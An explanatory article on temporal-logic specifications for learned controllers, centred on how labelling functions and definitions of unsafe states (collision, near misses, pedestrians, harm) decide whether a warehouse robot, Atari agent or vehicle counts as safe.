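# Temporal-logic specifications for learned controllers and the labelling of unsafe states

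## What a temporal-logic specification says and what it leaves to labels

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how facts change over time. Engineers use it to specify what a machine must always do, must never do, or must eventually do, in a form exact enough for a computer to check. A rule in temporal logic combines basic facts, such as "the robot is in the restricted zone", with operators such as "always" and "until". The logic defines what the operators mean, but the meaning of the basic facts has to be defined outside the logic.

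This division matters for learned controllers. A controller is the part of a machine that picks the next action from sensor readings. In a learned controller, training produces the rule for picking actions, usually as a neural network, so engineers did not write the rule and cannot check it line by line. They can, however, train and test the network against a temporal-logic specification, which is separate from the network. How far they can rely on the result depends on both the formula and whatever determines, at each moment, which basic facts hold. It is not obvious which is harder to get right.

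### States, actions and labels

Suppose a robot moves pallets around a warehouse that has a restricted zone. The robot may cross the zone during normal operation, but once an alarm goes off, it must stay out until a supervisor gives the all-clear. It must also never collide with anything.

The usual model for such a robot is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here a state would include the robot's position, speed and load, the positions of people nearby, and any signal that has just arrived. A policy π maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. In a learned controller, the network is the policy. Running the policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ….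 Most work in this area trains the policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to improve the numerical reward the policy earns.

The formula does not mention positions or speeds. Its vocabulary is a set AP of atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment and that the logic does not analyse further. The warehouse needs four of them:

- *collision*: the robot is hitting a person or an object
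- *zone*: the robot is in the restricted zone
- *alarm*: the alarm goes off at this step
- *cleared*: the supervisor gives the all-clear at this step

A labelling function L: S → 2^AP maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there. (2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP, which has 16 members here.) Applying L to every state of a trajectory gives a trace, L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, and whether the trajectory satisfies the formula depends only on this trace.

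Conventions differ a little. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) lets L depend on a state, an action and the next state, so that a label can mark an event that happens between the two states. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes three options for when to record the labels of a robot in continuous motion: whenever they change, whenever the robot enters a new cell of a map, or at a fixed interval. If a robot crosses the corner of the zone for a fifth of a second, the change-based method records *zone* in the trace, but sampling every half second may miss it.

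### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates a formula at a step i of a trace σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where each σᵢ is a set of labels. A proposition p is true at step i when p belongs to σᵢ. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual meanings, and the temporal operators work as follows.

| Formula | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 |
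| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true at step i, or φ is true at every step from i onwards |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. Strictly, LTL traces are infinite, but a variant called LTLf applies the same operators to finite traces, such as that of a warehouse shift. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) starts from LTLf.

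The robot's two rules now become:

- the collision rule, G ¬collision
- the alarm rule, G(alarm → (¬zone W cleared))

The alarm rule requires that whenever the alarm goes off, the robot be outside the zone from that step until the all-clear comes, or forever if it never comes.

The order of the symbols matters and is easy to get wrong. Tumova and colleagues give an example formula for an office robot that ends in ¬G epoxy, which they explain as an instruction to avoid the epoxy floor. By the definitions above, ¬G epoxy only rules out staying on the epoxy for ever, and the formula for avoiding it is G ¬epoxy.

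The collision rule is a safety property. Every trace that breaks it has a first step k at which *collision* is true, and nothing that happens after k can repair the damage. Computer scientists call the stretch up to k a bad prefix, and a safety property is one for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. With a liveness property, by contrast, any finite beginning can still continue into a trace that satisfies it. An example is G F charging, which requires the robot to return to its charger again and again. A robot that has not charged for a month has not yet broken this rule, since it may charge tomorrow, and so nobody can catch a liveness violation just by watching the robot run. A deadline changes that: "charge within the next 1,000 steps" is a safety property, because a missed deadline is a bad prefix. (Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, builds time bounds of this kind into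 its operators.)

The alarm rule is also a safety property, but only because it uses W. The formula ¬zone U cleared is equivalent to (¬zone W cleared) ∧ F cleared, so using U would also require the all-clear to arrive eventually. The robot can't control that, and it would violate the rule if the supervisor never gave the all-clear.

### A monitor for the alarm rule

Because the alarm rule is a safety property, a small finite-state machine, called a monitor automaton, can check it while the robot runs. One way to build the monitor is formula progression, a procedure that Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, use to track how much of a task remains. At each step the procedure reads one set of labels, replaces the propositions by their truth values, simplifies, and carries the remainder over to the next step.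 For weak until it relies on the identity

¬zone W cleared ≡ cleared ∨ (¬zone ∧ X(¬zone W cleared)),

which splits the requirement into a part about the present step and a part about the next.

The outstanding requirement at the start is the whole alarm rule, written R. A set of labels without *alarm* leaves R unchanged. A set with *alarm*, but with neither *zone* nor *cleared*, changes the requirement to R ∧ (¬zone W cleared), which is the general rule plus a duty to stay out of the zone until *cleared* appears. From there, *cleared* cancels the duty and returns the requirement to R, *zone* without *cleared* makes the whole requirement false, and any other set changes nothing. No further requirement can arise, so three states are enough: normal, restricted and violated.

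| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| normal | no alarm, or alarm together with cleared | normal |
| normal | alarm, without zone or cleared | restricted |
| normal | alarm and zone, without cleared | violated |
| restricted | cleared | normal |
| restricted | neither zone nor cleared | restricted |
| restricted | zone, without cleared | violated |
| violated | anything | violated |

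If the robot is inside the zone when the alarm goes off, the monitor moves immediately to the violated state, even if the robot was about to drive out. Making the rule more lenient requires changing the formula.

The alarm rule has no "satisfied" state because no finite run can guarantee that the rule will hold, since the robot could always be in the wrong place at a later alarm. The normal and restricted states therefore both mean that the outcome is still open. By contrast, an agent can complete the example task used by Pannacci and colleagues, which is to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. They give the agent a reward of 1 once the trace so far guarantees that the formula is true, −1 once it guarantees that the formula is false, and 0 while neither is guaranteed.

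The next table follows the monitor through seven steps. At step 4 the robot waits at the edge of the zone, with its wheels outside the painted line and its forks sticking out over the line. The labelling function L₁ makes *zone* true when the centre of the robot's base is over the line, and L₂ makes it true when any part of the robot is.

| Step | What happens | Labels under L₁ | Monitor | Labels under L₂ | Monitor |
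|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | robot drives down an aisle | {} | normal | {} | normal |
| 1 | robot crosses the zone | {zone} | normal | {zone} | normal |
| 2 | robot is clear of the zone | {} | normal | {} | normal |
| 3 | alarm goes off | {alarm} | restricted | {alarm} | restricted |
| 4 | robot waits, forks over the line | {} | restricted | {zone} | violated |
| 5 | supervisor gives the all-clear | {cleared} | normal | {cleared} | violated |
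| 6 | robot crosses the zone | {zone} | normal | {zone} | violated |

The robot's motion and the formula are identical in both runs. Only the label at step 4 differs, and this reverses the verdict. The two labelling functions ground *zone* differently, that is, they differ on which states of the world make it true. Neither has malfunctioned, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

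The running system can also assign the wrong label. Suppose the warehouse has chosen L₂, and the robot's microphone fails to pick up the alarm at step 3. The true label at that step is {alarm}, but the perceived label, the one the system assigns, is {}. The monitor then stays in the normal state throughout, although the robot broke the rule at step 4.

### The specification as a pair

The warehouse has therefore specified a pair, (φ, L), where φ is a formula and L is a labelling function. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) includes the labelling function in its definition of a task, along with an MDP without rewards and a reward machine (an automaton that reads labels and outputs rewards). It compares a specification without the labelling function to a boss's instruction to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*", where the order of events is clear but the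 employee has no idea what to do.

Proofs about a controller also depend on the labelling function L. They usually concern the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability as Pr(π ⊨ φ) and defines it as the share of the policy's trajectories whose traces satisfy φ. L produces those traces, so changing L can change the probability. If a proof shows that the robot obeys the alarm rule with probability 0.999 under L₁, showing the same under L₂ requires a new proof, or at least an argument that the robot rarely visits states where the two disagree. L also limits what any formula can express. Tumova and colleagues point out that a labelling function divides the state space into regions whose states all carry the same labels. If a crushed foot and a dented box both produce {collision}, no LTL formula over these four propositions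 can treat them differently.

None of this caused much trouble in program verification, where LTL originated. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic for verifying programs, in particular those that run side by side or, like operating systems, are not supposed to halt. The paper uses only F and G, since the until operator was added later. The paper's basic facts are about the values of program variables and which instruction each processor has reached. One example is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two programs are never both inside the code that uses a shared resource.

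For systems with finitely many states, Pnueli listed which propositions hold in which states in "a finite table", and sketched a procedure for checking formulas of the form G(p → F q). The procedure starts from each state where p holds and q does not, deletes every state where q holds from the graph of possible moves, and looks for an endless run through the remaining states, ignoring runs in which some processor never gets a turn. The property fails if such a run exists. p and q affect the answer only through the table, which determines where the procedure starts and which states it deletes. The table is a labelling function, and producing it for a program takes almost no work because the computer can read the variables exactly from memory. Pnueli remarked that the framework also covers programs that drive robots, and even biological systems, so long as they change in discrete steps, but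 took every worked example from programming.

A physical robot has no such table. Two of the propositions that Tumova and colleagues suggest for robots are "There is a cup on the table" and "The robot is at a safe distance from a human". Neither fact is stored in the robot's memory, so software has to estimate both from cameras and other sensors, and someone must first decide what distance from a human is safe. They note that when perception is noisy, the guarantees also have to become probabilistic.

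Engineers can define some propositions by arithmetic, which makes them harder to evaluate than a program variable but easier than a claim about a cup on a table. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025), every proposition has the form g(s) > 0 for some function g of the state, so a speed limit becomes v_max² − v² > 0. Olivieri and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that can pick up an object only if the robot is within distance r of it, the object's code is H123, and its weight is under 10. They observe that a programmer ordinarily writes separate code for each such condition and the logic treats the result as a black box, which makes errors more likely and the formula harder to interpret. They move the arithmetic into the formula, where a general-purpose solver evaluates it and people can inspect and reuse it. The solver still needs the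 robot's coordinates and the object's weight, however, and in a working warehouse those come from a positioning system and a stock database that may be wrong.

Most research assumes that L is available and correct. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) "assume a labelling function" to connect LTL to the MDP in *Jaxolotl*, a benchmark suite that includes a simulated warehouse. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes L as "a set of event detectors" that trigger when a proposition is present. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use hand-designed labelling functions on top of a simulator. Parac and colleagues call the assumption of perfect labels "a key limitation" of most methods for learning reward machines, and Pannacci and colleagues call a known grounding "unrealistic".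 These last three groups have a reason to stress the assumption, since they propose ways to do without perfect labels, but the first two papers describe their own set-ups in the same way and have no such reason.

Simulators make it easy to assume that the labels are correct. In SpecRLBench's navigation tasks, a robot may perceive its surroundings through a laser scanner or a camera image, but the benchmark computes the labels by comparing the robot's exact position with the exact boundaries of each region. The world is a set of variables in a computer's memory, as it was for Pnueli. Success rates on the benchmark therefore measure how well a policy follows formulas when the labels are correct, not how often the labels would be correct for a physical robot.

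In the warehouse, some of the four propositions would be harder to supply than others. The *alarm* label is closest to a program variable if the building's safety system sends the robot a message, and *cleared* can work the same way if the supervisor presses a button rather than waving. For *zone*, the robot needs a position estimate, an up-to-date map and a decision about whether the forks count. For *collision*, it might have a bumper switch, but the switch closes when the robot brushes through a plastic strip curtain and stays open when the top of its load catches a worker's sleeve.

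## Deciding which states count as unsafe

Somebody has to decide what *collision* covers before anyone can train or test a controller against G ¬collision. In the warehouse, that could be the engineer who writes the labelling code, the safety officer, or a regulator whose definition the company adopts. If nobody else decides, the engineer does so by picking a sensor, such as the bumper switch, and people may not notice that this was a choice.

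### What "collision" leaves open

The narrowest definition of *collision* is physical contact. Witnesses can usually agree on whether contact happened, but a robot that passes within a hand's breadth of workers at full speed breaks no rule under this definition until it hits someone. Under a near-miss definition, those passes also count as unsafe, but somebody has to choose a minimum distance and the robot has to measure how far away people are.

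Speed matters as well, since a robot that nudges a pallet into line and a robot that rams a rack both make contact. The choice of objects also matters, because a robot cannot obey a literal ban on touching anything when it has to touch the floor, its own load and any plastic strip curtain on its route. Fault is harder to determine from a state. When a worker walks into a parked robot, the positions at the moment of contact may be the same as if the robot had rolled into the worker, and only the speeds and the preceding seconds differ.

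Consider three candidate definitions:

- contact: the robot or its load touches a person or any object other than the floor
- impact: the moving robot or its load hits a person at any speed, or a rigid object at more than 0.5 m/s
- proximity: the robot is moving, and it or its load is within 0.5 m of a person

The table applies them to eight invented runs.

| Run | What happens | Contact | Impact | Proximity |
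|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot pushes through a strip curtain at 1 m/s | violation | – | – |
| 2 | robot nudges a pallet at 0.1 m/s | violation | – | – |
| 3 | robot hits a rack at 1.2 m/s, nobody near | violation | violation | – |
| 4 | worker walks into the parked robot | violation | – | – |
| 5 | load catches a worker's sleeve at 0.8 m/s | violation | violation | violation |
| 6 | robot passes a worker at 1.5 m/s, 0.3 m away | – | – | violation |
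| 7 | robot passes a worker at 0.2 m/s, 0.4 m away | – | – | violation |
| 8 | robot brakes suddenly, and a forklift some metres behind swerves into a rack | – | – | – |
| | Total | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The formula is G ¬collision throughout. Suppose that runs 1 to 4 came from an old version of the controller and runs 5 to 8 from a new one. If collision is defined by contact, the new version is better, with one violation against the old version's four. If it is defined by proximity, the new version is worse, with three violations against none. If it is defined by impact, the two versions have the same number of violations. A company could therefore pick a definition to support either releasing the new version or holding it back.

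The engineers can avoid some of the trouble by replacing *collision* with several propositions, such as *touches_person*, *touches_rack* and *near_person*. The formula can then treat them differently, and the distinction stays in the logs for anyone who later disagrees. However, this requires building more detectors, and each still needs its threshold.

Splitting the proposition does not help with states that nobody thought to name. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers of driverless cars to keep their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. A car that blocks an ambulance touches nothing and may be standing still, so it satisfies all three definitions above. People usually discover such an omission when something goes wrong and the monitor reports no violation.

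### A hand-made library for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) tests whether agents trained to get high scores in about 30 Atari games also play safely. The games come with no definition of safety, so the paper uses 43 properties written by hand. Each property divides a game's states into safe and unsafe, and an agent satisfies it by never entering an unsafe state. The paper calls the choice of properties "highly subjective".

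Some of the properties are easy to satisfy. In *Assault*, the player loses a life if the gun fires too often and overheats. The property *overheat* marks that event as unsafe, but an agent can always avoid it by holding fire, even one frame before the limit. The property *no-strike* in *Bowling* is much harder to satisfy because it marks every failure to score a strike as unsafe, which requires near-perfect play. To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers identified two groups of properties. "Shallow" properties are those whose violation an agent could still have avoided by acting differently at some point in the last ten frames. "Minimal" properties are those an agent must satisfy to reach even 10% of a human reference score, such as not missing every pin.

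The labels turned out to need work too. The entire state of an Atari game is 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, but nobody had a key to what the bytes meant, and the researchers found it difficult to define even simple properties on them. They used three other sources:

- The emulator reports how many lives remain, so a state in which the number drops is unsafe for any property about dying.
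- The score supplies other labels. In *Boxing*, an opponent wins by knockout after 100 hits, so the code adds up the lost points and reports a knockout at −100.
- For the rest, the code examines the screen image, looking for particular colours in particular places or tracking objects as they move. *Overheat* needs this method, because the penalty for overheating is the same as for any other death.

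Labels from pixels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes, even with graphics as crude as these.

The researchers then tested seven agents trained with five learning algorithms. They started each game from 30 initial states and counted a property as satisfied only if all 30 runs stayed safe. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. All seven agents violated the same 24 of the 43 properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and three of those were minimal.

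The totals depend on which properties the library contains. With more properties like *no-strike*, the pass rate would have been lower without any change in the agents, and a critic could fairly say that failing to bowl a strike endangers nobody. *Overheat* is a better test because it is easy to satisfy and an agent that violates it loses a life, yet every agent violated it. Both properties count equally towards the figure of 24. The paper's conclusion that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time is hard to reconcile with its data. No agent satisfied half of the properties, and one agent violated 26 properties in every run, even after the researchers added a shield to block unsafe actions.

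### Road crashes and near misses in the air

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle that touches nothing is still involved if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. On a public road, run 8 in the table above would therefore be a crash involving the robot.

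Whether a company must report the crash depends on further thresholds. The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, from "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | report within 5 days | report within 5 days |
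| vehicle towed away | report within 5 days | – |
| property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | monthly report | – |
| property damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | monthly report | – |
| property damage of $1,000 or less, in other cases | – | – |

In the last two rows, whether a crash must be reported depends on something close to fault. An operator must report a crash if its robotaxi rolls into a parked car and does $800 of damage, but not if another driver rolls into the robotaxi and does the same damage. NHTSA introduced the damage threshold in the 2025 amendment, so counts from before and after June 2025 don't measure the same thing. The advocacy group Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new version "carves out some previously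 required reporting".

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end, so handing control back five seconds before impact does not exempt the crash. This definition includes a temporal condition, which an engineer could instead put in the logic by defining separate propositions *engaged* and *crash* and writing a formula that forbids *crash* within 30 seconds of any step where *engaged* is true. Both methods give the same verdicts, but the second lets people see the 30-second limit in the formula and change it without editing the labelling code.

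People may apply a written definition unevenly. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed records may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it learns of more of them.

Aviation has several definitions of a near midair collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or in which a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The crew determines whether one occurred, and the FAA counted events at any distance if the crew believed they qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety*, a report on the agency's database. The standard for collision-avoidance equipment uses only distance, with thresholds of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, according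 to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022). For some years the government also sorted near midair collisions by severity. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists a class for escapes due to chance, typically at under 100 feet, and another called "no hazard".

These differences came under scrutiny after 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington and 67 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked for warning signs in earlier data. Its chairwoman presented the analysis to Congress in testimony, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which gives these monthly averages for encounters near the airport:

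| Criterion | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 390 |
| airplane and helicopter on one of two routes within 1,000 feet | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 65.6 |
| the same, within 500 feet | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 5.6 |
| cockpit equipment instructs a crew to avoid another aircraft | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | about 15 |

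The rows cover different traffic and periods, but the second and third are directly comparable, and in those two, halving the distance cuts the count by a factor of nearly 12. FlightGlobal reported that only 85 of the 15,214 encounters that met the widest criterion were closer than about 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically.

The FAA also had software that picked out risky operations by objective criteria. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff then reviewed the reports by judgement, focusing mainly on whether anyone had broken a regulation. They classified none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. A manager told investigators that reviewers might differ on what they perceived as a possible collision. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines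 Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that no standard definition of a close encounter existed, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA create an objective one. The position data had existed for years, but there was no agreed threshold for "too close" and no staff assigned to count the encounters that crossed it.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic law looks like a better source of unsafe states, because legislators have already settled much of the question of fault, and a driver who obeys every rule and gets hit has violated nothing. Researchers have translated parts of traffic law into logic. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll studied the legal texts, expressed rules for dual carriageways in LTL, and tested the formulas on a public dataset. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction,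 and Planning* (2025) lists similar work for interstates and intersections. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) cites a version of Germany's intersection rules in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators.

The law does not supply all the numbers, however. Esterle and colleagues describe traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined". Take a rule that tells drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One natural reading is that the driver must be able to stop behind that vehicle if it brakes hard. If the follower travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at rate b, and the leader travels at speed u and brakes at rate c, comparing where the two come to rest gives a minimum gap of

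d = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, d is 15 m for a reaction time of half a second and 30 m for one second. If the reaction time is one second but the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower only at 6 m/s², d is about 49 m. A car following at 35 m is therefore safe under the first two sets of assumptions and in violation under the third, and somebody other than the legislator has to choose which set to use.

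*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) divides each traffic rule into spatial aspects, for which it introduces a dedicated spatial logic, and temporal aspects, which it models with timed automata. It also proposes running the automata for several rules in parallel to find pairs of rules that no car could obey together. This check does not determine whether the safe distance in a rule should be 30 m or 49 m.

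### Whether "pedestrian" needs a definition

Gaps and speeds are quantities, but many rules also mention kinds of things, such as pedestrians. The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and colleagues have argued that engineers should give up on formally specifying how to recognise such things in images. A formal requirement for a pedestrian detector would need a condition on pixel values that holds for images of people in any clothing, posture and light, and for no other images. Nobody can write that condition, which is why engineers train detectors from examples. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) build on this argument in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

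Classification mistakes also differ in their consequences. For example, mistaking a distant pedestrian for a cyclist may not change what the car does. The proposed remedy is to set requirements for the whole system in physical terms, such as "maintain a safe distance of 5 m from obstacles". A tester can check this by measuring the distance, without knowing anything about the detector.

The argument is convincing about pixels, but the system-level rule still depends on how its objects are defined. In Badithela and colleagues' main example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before that stretch if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. Both system-level requirements contain the proposition "the object is a pedestrian", which refers to the object's true class. The error rates in their analysis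 come from a dataset already labelled with true classes. Somebody has to assign those classes to real images, and decide whether a person on a scooter or a child in a pushchair is a pedestrian.

Using the word "obstacles" to cover every object does not remove the need to distinguish between kinds of objects. The warehouse robot must come within 5 m of a pallet to pick it up, and in a narrow aisle it is always within 5 m of a shelf, so the engineers would have to exempt pallets and shelves.

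Moving to system level lets people write the definition in words instead of pixels. They can't define a pedestrian in pixels, but they can in words, and they can apply that definition to cases. NHTSA's order, for example, defines a "vulnerable road user" as anyone who is not an occupant of a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, and states that this includes wheelchair users, motorcyclists and people on tractors. A driver in a parked car becomes a vulnerable road user on stepping out. The line is somewhat arbitrary, but two people who read the definition will mostly agree on which side a person falls.

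Rules can also apply to the list of objects that the perception software reports, a level between pixels and the whole system. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, designed a logic for such rules. One example requires that each new object receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. In a sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector broke this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian within three frames. The same weakness contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The sensors had detected her, but the software never settled on one class and so could not predict her path.

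Rules of this kind need no definition of "cyclist", and a program can often check them without knowing the true classes. For the same reason, they catch only inconsistency, so software that reported every cyclist as a pedestrian from start to finish would pass.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ask whether the software must get right every object within range of the laser scanner or every object that covers at least a certain number of pixels. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose weighting objects by the danger they pose. For each object they compute its present distance, the closest distance it would reach if both it and the car kept their velocities, and the time until then. A worker 10 m ahead of the warehouse robot and 2 m to the side, with the gap closing at 2 m/s, would come within 2 m in 5 seconds and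 get a high weight. A nearer forklift that is driving away would get a lower weight. When they ranked nine detectors on a public dataset with these weights, the order differed in many settings from the standard ranking, so which detector is best depends on which objects count.

### Making the unsafe set deliberately too large

Engineers who are unsure exactly which states are unsafe can label a larger set that contains all of them. A controller that avoids the larger set also avoids the unsafe states. Suppose being within 0.5 m of a person is unsafe and the robot's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2 m. If the robot treats every estimate below 0.7 m as unsafe, it will never miss a truly unsafe state, though it will sometimes react to people who are nearly 0.9 m away. A margin can allow for disagreements about the definition of unsafe as well as measurement errors. The margin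 in this example works only as long as the 0.2 m bound holds, and trained classifiers usually come with error rates instead of bounds.

Whether a broad or narrow definition of a proposition is more cautious depends on where the proposition appears in the formula. In the alarm rule, G(alarm → (¬zone W cleared)), defining *zone* or *alarm* more broadly makes the rule stricter. Defining *cleared* more broadly makes it looser, because the robot may then re-enter the zone after something that only resembled an all-clear, so a careful engineer defines *cleared* as narrowly as possible. For some propositions, neither choice is cautious. The car in the pavement example must stop for pedestrians and must not stop when there are none, so a broad definition of "pedestrian" helps it meet the first requirement but makes it more likely to violate the second. Badithela and colleagues note that designers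 of safety-critical systems usually try to miss as few objects as possible, but that this is not always the best way to satisfy a formal specification.

A large unsafe set may leave the controller unable to do its job. In an aisle 3 m wide, a robot 1 m wide can pass a worker standing against the far shelf and leave more than a metre between them. Under a 5 m rule, the robot has to wait until the worker leaves. If the rule also applies when the robot is stationary, any worker can cause a violation by walking up to the robot, so no policy can guarantee that the rule holds. For a similar reason, Ceccarelli and Montecchi score reliability as well as safety when they evaluate detectors for cars. A detector that reports danger everywhere misses nothing, but the needless stops make the car unreliable.

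People who receive the warnings also learn to discount them. Air traffic controllers have a conflict alert that sounds when software predicts that two aircraft may come too close. Homendy cites a 2007 study in which an estimated 81–87% of 607 such alerts were nuisances, and warns that such rates may desensitise controllers. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. When it sounded for the two aircraft that collided, the controller took about six seconds to respond, first finishing an exchange with another helicopter.

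Shrinking the set of unsafe states also carries risk. Below a certain altitude, the airliner's collision-avoidance equipment does not issue instructions to climb or descend, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. In simulations of the accident with a newer version of the equipment, allowing those instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. The NTSB recommended that the FAA study lower altitude limits and make conflict alerts differ by severity, since alerts for distant and imminent conflicts currently sound the same. The warehouse can also distinguish levels of severity, with a wide proposition, *near_person*, that makes the robot slow down and a narrow one, *touches_person*, that the robot must never make true.

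## Whether harm can be a label on a state

Every definition of *collision* so far depends on what happened, including who touched what, how fast and in what order. A company might prefer a broader rule, G ¬harm, which would let the robot touch people when that does them good. The company would then need a labelling function that makes *harm* true in the right states. But on the leading accounts of harm, whether an action harmed someone depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which no sensor can record.

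Suppose a robot pushes two workers, Ana and Ben, and each suffers the same arm fracture. It pushed Ana out from under a collapsing rack that would have killed her, but it pushed Ben for no reason. Most people would say that the robot harmed Ben but not Ana. A labelling function that takes only the workers' present condition as input has to give both the same label.

### Comparing with a default action

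Many philosophers hold that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this view into a formula. They use a structural causal model M, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and from random background factors. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one keeps the background factors as they were, changes the action and recomputes the outcome. The harm done by action a in context x with outcome y is

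h(a, x, y; M) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here ā is a default action, Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced, and U is the person's utility. For each outcome y* that the default action might have led to, the formula multiplies how much better off the person would have been by the probability of y*, given what actually happened. If the person would have been worse off, the maximum sets the term to zero.

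Let the utility be 1 for an unhurt worker, 0.6 for one with a broken arm and 0 for a dead one.

| Worker | Default action | Utility under the default | Harm of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | stay still | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | push her clear more gently | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | stay still | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | do what this controller usually does, which is to push | 0.6 | 0 |

The formula matches most people's judgement if the default is to stay still. If the default is to push gently, Ana's rescue counts as harmful, and if the default is to follow the controller's usual behaviour, the push that broke Ben's arm counts as harmless.

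The default also determines whether the robot can do harm by failing to act. If it stands still while the rack kills Ana, the harm is zero when the default is standing still, because no action is harmful compared with itself. The harm is 0.6 when the default is pushing workers clear. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They compare it to the control treatment in a medical trial, which the researchers have to choose, and consider the question "was this harmful?" ambiguous until someone specifies the comparison.

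### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a risky one cures 80% and kills 20%. In their causal model, three independent background factors decide what happens to each patient: 50% are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to the gentle treatment, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. If the default is no treatment and survival is all that matters, the expected values are:

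| | Gentle treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit: survives, would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Harm: dies, would have survived untreated | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that considers only expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer the gentle treatment.

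A patient who died after the risky treatment must have been allergic, but nobody knows whether the patient was also robust, so the formula gives a harm of 0.5. Two such patients can have identical medical records even though the treatment harmed only one of them. A label also has to be true or false, so somebody would have to choose the value of h at which *harm* becomes true.

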